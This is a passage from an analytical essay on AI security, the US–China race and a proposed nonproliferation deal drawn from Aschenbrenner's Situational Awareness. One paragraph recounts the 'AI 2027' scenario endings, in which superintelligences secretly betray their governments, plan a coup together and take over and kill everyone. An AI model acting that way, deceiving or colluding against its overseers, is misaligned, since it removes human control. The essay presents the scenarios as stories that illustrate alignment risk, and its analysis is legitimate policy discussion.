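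Anthropic also promised a higher standard that would stop states. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an EA Forum post, found that no other company claimed to have that aim, and doubted that Anthropic would achieve it on time. Anthropic had promised to have the standard in place once AI could speed up progress dramatically, by a factor of roughly 2.5 in algorithms. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues presented evidence that Anthropic was already progressing at about twice its historical rate. The two measures differ, but they suggest that the deadline in that version of the policy is close. The first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared only in May 2026, so two years after RAND named the top level, specialists were still working out what it requires.

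Lower levels of security are still worth having. The Apollo researcher argues that a major intelligence agency that stole a model would probably try to keep it from terrorists, so it helps to reduce the number of possible thieves even if the most capable can still get in. Defences that stopped North Korea but not China would help with nonproliferation, as Aschenbrenner wants, but would not protect the US lead over China.

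### What secrecy costs

Aschenbrenner expected the objection that strict security would slow American research. He replied that a company might not want to accept a 10% slowdown alone, because its competitors would overtake it, but that the country would be better off if every company accepted it. America would then keep an advantage that grew at 90% of the old speed, he argued, instead of having none. He also thought that tightening security gradually would be less disruptive than a sudden crackdown just before superintelligence. Some later writers agreed about the competitive problem. One argued on LessWrong that even a safety-minded company shouldn't adopt SL5 by itself, partly because of pressure from less careful rivals.

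The Apollo researcher expects the slowdown to be much larger, and perhaps worst for safety work. Many of the most promising safety experiments require broad access to the most powerful models, which strict security removes. Researchers would wait for approval to run experiments, see fewer of their colleagues' results and lose much of the help they now get from the newest models. The Apollo researcher still supports strict security despite these drawbacks.

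Security that slows safety research is a problem for the plan, because the lead is meant to give safety researchers time. If security halved their speed, a two-year lead would give them one year's worth of work. That is still far more than the two months they might have after a theft, and security would have to slow them twelvefold to cancel the benefit. But this assumes that the security works. If China gets the weights anyway, America will have slowed its research without keeping its lead.

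*Spy Mania* (2025), a Substack article partly about the essay's influence, reports that suspicion of spying and the visa problems it causes were leading talented Chinese people to turn down AI jobs in America or forcing them to go home, where they would help foreign companies without stealing anything. Mowshowitz thought the laboratories obviously should not ban foreigners. He recalled that Ian Jacob, Churchill's military secretary, had said the Allies won the Second World War because they had the better German scientists.

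### What has leaked since 2024

The clearest espionage case, against the Google engineer Linwei Ding, predates the essay. Aschenbrenner cited Ding's arrest, for thefts in 2022 and 2023, as probably only a small part of the problem. Ding was convicted in January 2026 on 14 counts of economic espionage and trade-secret theft, according to *America's AI Boom Comes With a National Security Question*, an opinion piece in Splice Today. The verdict confirms that an insider could take valuable secrets from a company with unusually good security, but it is little evidence of whether that has become harder.

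In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026), Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations, and it accused Cathedral of overstating the risk. The weights may well be much better protected than the rest of the company. But if Cathedral did reach internal messages, even a start-up without a state's resources could get into a place where researchers might discuss their ideas.

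Neither case shows a government trying to copy a frontier model, but a government that had succeeded would have good reason to keep it secret. Distillation leaves more evidence, because the owner of the better model can see who is using that model. Chinese developers have been credibly accused of using distillation to catch up, but it doesn't explain all of their progress. The research group Epoch AI considers some of DeepSeek's changes to model design real innovations.

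### Is the lead still worth guarding?

Aschenbrenner expected open-weight models, which anyone can download, to fall well behind the secret ones. Mowshowitz gave that about a 70% chance, and said that in a true race the US could not tolerate open-weight models staying close. The gap has instead narrowed. Britain's AI Security Institute found open-weight models six to ten months behind in its 2025 tests. In 2026 it reported that on cybersecurity tasks DeepSeek's V4-Pro was comparable to Anthropic's Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.

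American businesses now use these models too. In November 2026, The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* described a congressional report that named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor, a coding tool. The companies chose Chinese models because they were cheap, easy to customise and good enough. The Republican committee chairs behind the report called this a security risk and wanted to keep the models out of federal contract work.

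In mid-2026, the keeper of the EA Forum scorecard reviewed eight of the essay's predictions after two years and marked only one "wrong", the one about open-weight models. Of the others, three were on track, two were open and two were too early to grade. The reviewer, who wrote with substantial help from Claude, argues that this mistake damages the essay's foreign policy. If anyone can download a nearly equal model a few months later, securing the original only delays rivals. Concentrated computing power then brings less advantage, and there is less reason to race. Distillation strengthens the argument because it gives rivals an inexpensive way around the security.

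The author also gave the best counter-argument, that the very best models are still closed, as Aschenbrenner predicted on a narrow reading. A commenter added that investors were still investing heavily in the companies that make these models, and that open models were not close enough to make an arms race less urgent. The author replied that investors might be paying for the chance to be first, even if others soon catch up, but was not confident of this. The grade would return to "open" if the gap exceeded about 18 months for two generations of models in a row.

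Calling the prediction wrong seems a little harsh. Aschenbrenner predicted a large American advantage unless the companies leaked their methods, which he expected them to do if nobody heeded his warnings. A small gap is consistent with that, but it is also consistent with Chinese engineers being skilled enough to keep up on their own, and the size of the gap can't show which explanation is right.

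Either way, security can only preserve an existing lead, and three to six months is far short of the two years in the plan. America's lead may be larger than its public models suggest, though. AISI warned that its comparison did not predict whether open-weight developers would match the more recent jumps in ability from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The companies also use some models internally that they release later or not at all. Rivals would most want to steal those models, and *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) argues that the companies' security is not yet good enough to protect them.

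## Would China accept the deal?

Situational Awareness proposes a deal in which China, once it had clearly lost the race, would accept the nonproliferation regime in return for noninterference and a share of the benefits. Aschenbrenner doesn't say how large that share would be, who would inspect whom, or what China could do if the US broke the agreement.

Chinese leaders would accept the deal only if they believed they had lost, saw nothing to gain from attacking first, trusted the promise of noninterference, and valued the benefits above the independence they would give up.

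### Would Chinese leaders think they had lost?

Sam Harsimony doubted that superintelligence could disable nuclear arsenals in time, and he expected countries that were behind to catch up quickly. Mowshowitz expected the leader to pull further ahead unless someone stole its model weights. He also thought the leader could reliably disable nuclear weapons or defend against them, though he couldn't say exactly how.

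Disabling China's nuclear weapons would have to work almost perfectly. In the podcast interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, the two national-security researchers argue that even a first strike that destroyed 95% of an arsenal would leave the attacker open to unacceptable damage. If China had 500 warheads, 25 would survive. Some states also have systems designed to retaliate even if a cyberattack disables their command networks. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale argues instead that AI-assisted research could make a disarming strike practical.

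Nobody can yet say whether China would accept the deal, because the answer depends on weapons that nobody has invented. But the deal requires Chinese leaders to believe, before any war, that their arsenal no longer protects them. The US would find that hard to prove. China might think the US was bluffing unless it revealed how it tracked Chinese submarines, but then China would find new ways to hide them.

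In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates a chance of about 70% that China would expect to be almost completely disempowered if the US alone developed superintelligence. Delaney defines this as the Communist Party falling or China ceasing to be a great power. One reason for doubt is that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Chinese leaders may also expect to catch up, because their companies have so far stayed within months of the frontier.

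### Would they attack first?

If Chinese leaders did become convinced, they would have a reason to attack as well as a reason to settle. Futerman argues that nuclear deterrence has helped keep the peace between great powers since 1945, so a country that saw its rival about to escape deterrence might think a pre-emptive strike was justified. To rule this out, the US would have to gain the ability to defeat China's deterrent before China noticed that the US was close. Futerman thinks such a large and expensive project is unlikely to go unnoticed unless China isn't paying attention, in which case the US has much less need to race.

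Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the AI safety organisation Palisade Research, worried that a nuclear power might bomb another country's data centres earlier, as soon as its spies reported that the AI there could improve itself. He wasn't sure that governments would do this, but thought the possibility gave them a reason to coordinate.

Aschenbrenner himself writes that the incentives for first strikes will be "tremendous", at least initially. He explains in a footnote that countries will want to disable a rival's computing clusters before it gains an irreversible advantage.

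Mowshowitz presumed that uncertainty would usually keep the contest from turning into a war, though he was less confident about Taiwan. He reasoned that progress towards superintelligence is gradual and outsiders can't tell exactly how close a rival is, so there may never be an obvious "now or never" moment. By contrast, the LessWrong post *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that weapons technology has so far advanced slowly enough for rivals to protect their ability to retaliate, and that AI could take away the time they need to do so.

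*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives sabotage a central role. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They expect any country that tries to monopolise superintelligence to provoke its rivals into disabling the project. A rival could begin with spying and covert tampering, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb the data centres if all else failed. They call this situation "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it is already the default.

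On this view, China would not wait for an America with superintelligence to dictate terms. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the US seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. An American project would also be hard to protect from attack. Building a data centre deep underground might take three to five times as long, and insiders and hackers could still get at it.

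Delaney thinks that if China expected to be disempowered, there is about a 60% chance it would sabotage American AI enough to delay it by at least six months. China would have good reasons to hesitate, including fear of escalation and the lack of a clear point at which an AI project becomes intolerable. If China went ahead, Delaney gives a 60% chance that the US would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three estimates gives about a 25% chance that sabotage or the threat of it stops the US from developing superintelligence alone.

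On the same numbers, there is a 28% chance (0.7 × 0.4) of the easiest route to Aschenbrenner's deal, in which China expects disempowerment but does not delay the US by six months, either because it doesn't try or because its sabotage doesn't work. There is also about a 17% chance that China causes a serious delay and the US presses on anyway, which is the path most likely to lead to war. Delaney's estimates are personal judgements and only a rough guide, but they suggest that Aschenbrenner is too quick to assume that a losing China would have no other option.

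A good offer might reduce the danger of a Chinese attack by giving a desperate government something to lose. But Aschenbrenner would wait until it was clear the US would win, and China has most reason to attack before then, while an attack could still change the result. The US could make the offer earlier, but China would then have less reason to accept terms that assume it will lose.

Secrecy makes the deal harder to time. If Aschenbrenner succeeded in keeping spies out, as he wants to, Chinese leaders would have to guess how close America was to superintelligence, and might guess wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues instead want rivals to be able to inspect one another's data centres, to prevent attacks on those that are only running chatbots.

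### What would hold America to its promise?

Delaney finds it hard to imagine anything the US could say or do in advance that would still bind it once China had accepted the deal and the US had completed its advantage, because the usual forms of international pressure would no longer work. One idea is to train American AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block anyone who tries to build a system without that rule. Delaney suspects the US would be reluctant to restrict itself so tightly. China would also need a way to check that the systems had the rule.

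Aschenbrenner's argument gives Chinese leaders reason to worry that the US would break its promise. He writes that superintelligence will give whoever controls it the power to crush opposition, and that anyone would find it hard not to use that power. He hopes the American constitution will restrain the US, but it was not written to protect the Chinese Communist Party. He also calls the party a danger to freedom everywhere and fears that superintelligence could make its rule permanent. A future president who agreed with him might feel obliged to break the promise.

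China would have some reason to trust the US. Winter-Levy and Lalwani note that the US did not use its brief nuclear monopoly to conquer the world. Delaney adds that even a country certain to win a war might not think it worth fighting, especially if some of its cities were still at risk. China would be safest if it kept enough nuclear weapons to punish a betrayal, but then the US would not have the complete dominance that Aschenbrenner expects.

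The AI systems might also break the deal themselves. In one of the two endings of "AI 2027", the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, American and Chinese superintelligences negotiate a peace treaty in 2028. China's system secretly betrays Beijing in exchange for a share of the resources in space, and around 2030 the Communist Party falls in a bloodless coup that the two systems have planned for years. In the other ending, neither country's system is loyal, and the treaty helps the systems take over and kill everyone. These are stories rather than evidence, but they illustrate that a promise of noninterference also depends on both countries' AI systems being aligned.

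The deal fairly closely resembles a plan that the American financier Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in June 1946, when only the US had the atomic bomb. Under Baruch's plan, an international authority would control dangerous nuclear work everywhere, promote peaceful uses, and carry out inspections, and no great power could veto punishments for violations. The US would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the US to give up its bombs first, and it tested its own bomb in 1949.

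Futerman thinks the Baruch Plan failed partly because the US already had the bomb, and the Soviets would not give up building one while the US kept its arsenal. He concludes that an agreement on superintelligence should be easier now, while nobody has it and neither side can be sure of building it first.

The 1946 case is not conclusive. Stalin already had a bomb project and did not want foreign inspectors in a closed country, so he might have refused the offer even if the US had had no bombs. Aschenbrenner could also say that a handful of bombs was never a decisive advantage, and that Stalin knew he could catch up. But China might believe the same about AI, and decide to catch up rather than accept shared benefits from a rival that was clearly ahead, as the Soviet Union did in 1946.

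### How much are the benefits worth?

Bogdan Ionut Cirstea, an AI safety researcher, wished Aschenbrenner had paid more attention to how much there would be to share. He pointed to a talk by Eric Drexler, best known for his early work on nanotechnology. Drexler used a simple model in which each country's satisfaction rises with the logarithm of its resources. Every doubling is then worth the same, so going from one unit to two adds as much satisfaction as going from 500,000 to a million.

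Suppose superintelligence multiplies the world's resources by a million, which is about 20 doublings, and each doubling is worth one point to a country. A country that gets everything scores 20, one that gets half scores 19, and one that loses and stays where it is today scores 0. If *p* is the chance of winning, gambling for everything is worth 20*p* points on average, which beats a guaranteed 19 only when *p* is above 95%. Even a guaranteed 1% of the total would be worth about 13.3 points, so gambling would be a mistake for a country with less than a two-thirds chance of winning.

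Under these assumptions, a China that had already lost the race would do better to accept almost any share than to gamble. The US also has a reason to be generous, because it would lose only one point in 20 by giving away half. It should be willing to do that if it removed more than a 5% risk that a desperate China would destroy everything.

However, the model leaves out security. Resources can buy weapons, and a government may care more about whether its rival can destroy it than about how rich it is. If a country cares only about its share compared with its rival's, half is worth half of everything, and gambling makes sense once the chance of winning passes 50%. The model also assumes that the share is certain. If Chinese leaders thought there was only a 60% chance that the US would hand over the share, the threshold would fall from 95% to 57%.

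It is also unclear what a "peaceful benefit" would be. If the US handed over medicines and cheap goods but kept the AI that designed them, China would depend on its rival for its prosperity. If it handed over the AI, China could use it for weapons research. The nuclear bargain Aschenbrenner takes as his model had the same problem. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor supplied by Canada, using American heavy water.

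India's example also suggests that China might put its independence first. India refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considered discriminatory, and tested more weapons in 1998, when American power was near its peak. It was willing to face sanctions rather than accept a lower status. China is far stronger than India was then, and Aschenbrenner would be asking it to give up more.

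### An agreement before anyone has won

Drexler's argument is strongest while neither side is 95% sure of winning, because both should then prefer to share. Several of Aschenbrenner's critics wanted an agreement at that stage, with the same rules for both countries.

Rob Bensinger wanted a worldwide halt, but suggested a first step for governments that weren't yet convinced. They would restrict frontier AI development to a small number of computing clusters and monitor all of them in the same way. The rules would apply equally to every country that signed, with no government exempt. People might still be able to rent chips in these clusters and adapt freely available models. The main purpose would be to make a shutdown possible if enough governments later decided they needed one. Greg Colbourn proposed a global nonproliferation treaty that would begin with the US and China.

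Under either proposal, China would not have to admit defeat or rely on the goodwill of a country it could no longer resist. If the US cheated, China could leave the agreement and resume its own work. This makes the promise easier to trust than the one in Aschenbrenner's plan, but both governments would have to want the limits and be able to detect violations.

Hendrycks and colleagues would reach an agreement through deterrence. They dismiss a voluntary pause because armies want the abilities it would forbid, and they expect countries to break any treaty that lacks the threat of force. But they think the threat of sabotage could restrain both sides long enough to set up inspections. If relations improved, the countries could then develop superintelligence slowly under joint supervision and negotiate how to share the benefits. China would negotiate while it could still stop the project, so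 it would have much more bargaining power than in Aschenbrenner's version.

Hanania was more optimistic than most people that China would agree to slow AI research if the US decided this was the best course, because he thought Chinese officials take their cues from the West. If he is right, an American slowdown would do more to persuade Beijing than American threats, but so far the US has shown little restraint for China to copy.

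Mowshowitz was less hopeful. His estimates implied only a one-in-five chance of a good deal in practice, though he took America's record of wrecking good offers as a reason to push harder. Those odds are poor, but Aschenbrenner's later deal also needs both sides to agree, and China would have just lost the race.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, think China would sign an agreement in order to cheat, and they compare this with Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's poor record on arms control. They say American courts would make American companies comply, while the Communist Party would shield Chinese companies from having to. Because China is behind, it would gain if the rules slowed everyone else down. They also argue that inspectors could not check AI the way they check missiles, because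 the same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign. They would rather the United States deny China advanced chips and move as fast as possible.

Cheating is a real danger. The Soviet Union ran an enormous secret bioweapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, but that treaty had no inspections. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles did, and the two superpowers destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under it. AI would be harder to inspect than missiles. But Dodge and Hochberg partly undercut their own case, because if the US can track advanced chips well enough to keep them from China, inspectors should be able to count many of them too. Inspectors would still have to find out what the chips were doing. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors might eventually check this without revealing a company's secrets.

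The US and China have done little to find out whether such an agreement could work. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In 2025, China published a plan calling for international cooperation on AI, while the Trump administration called its plan *Winning the Race*. As of late 2026, no agreement between the two countries limits how capable an AI system either may build. Kokotajlo and his co-authors have since written "AI 2040", a roadmap for delaying superintelligence in which the US and China avoid a race by being extremely open with each other about their AI research.
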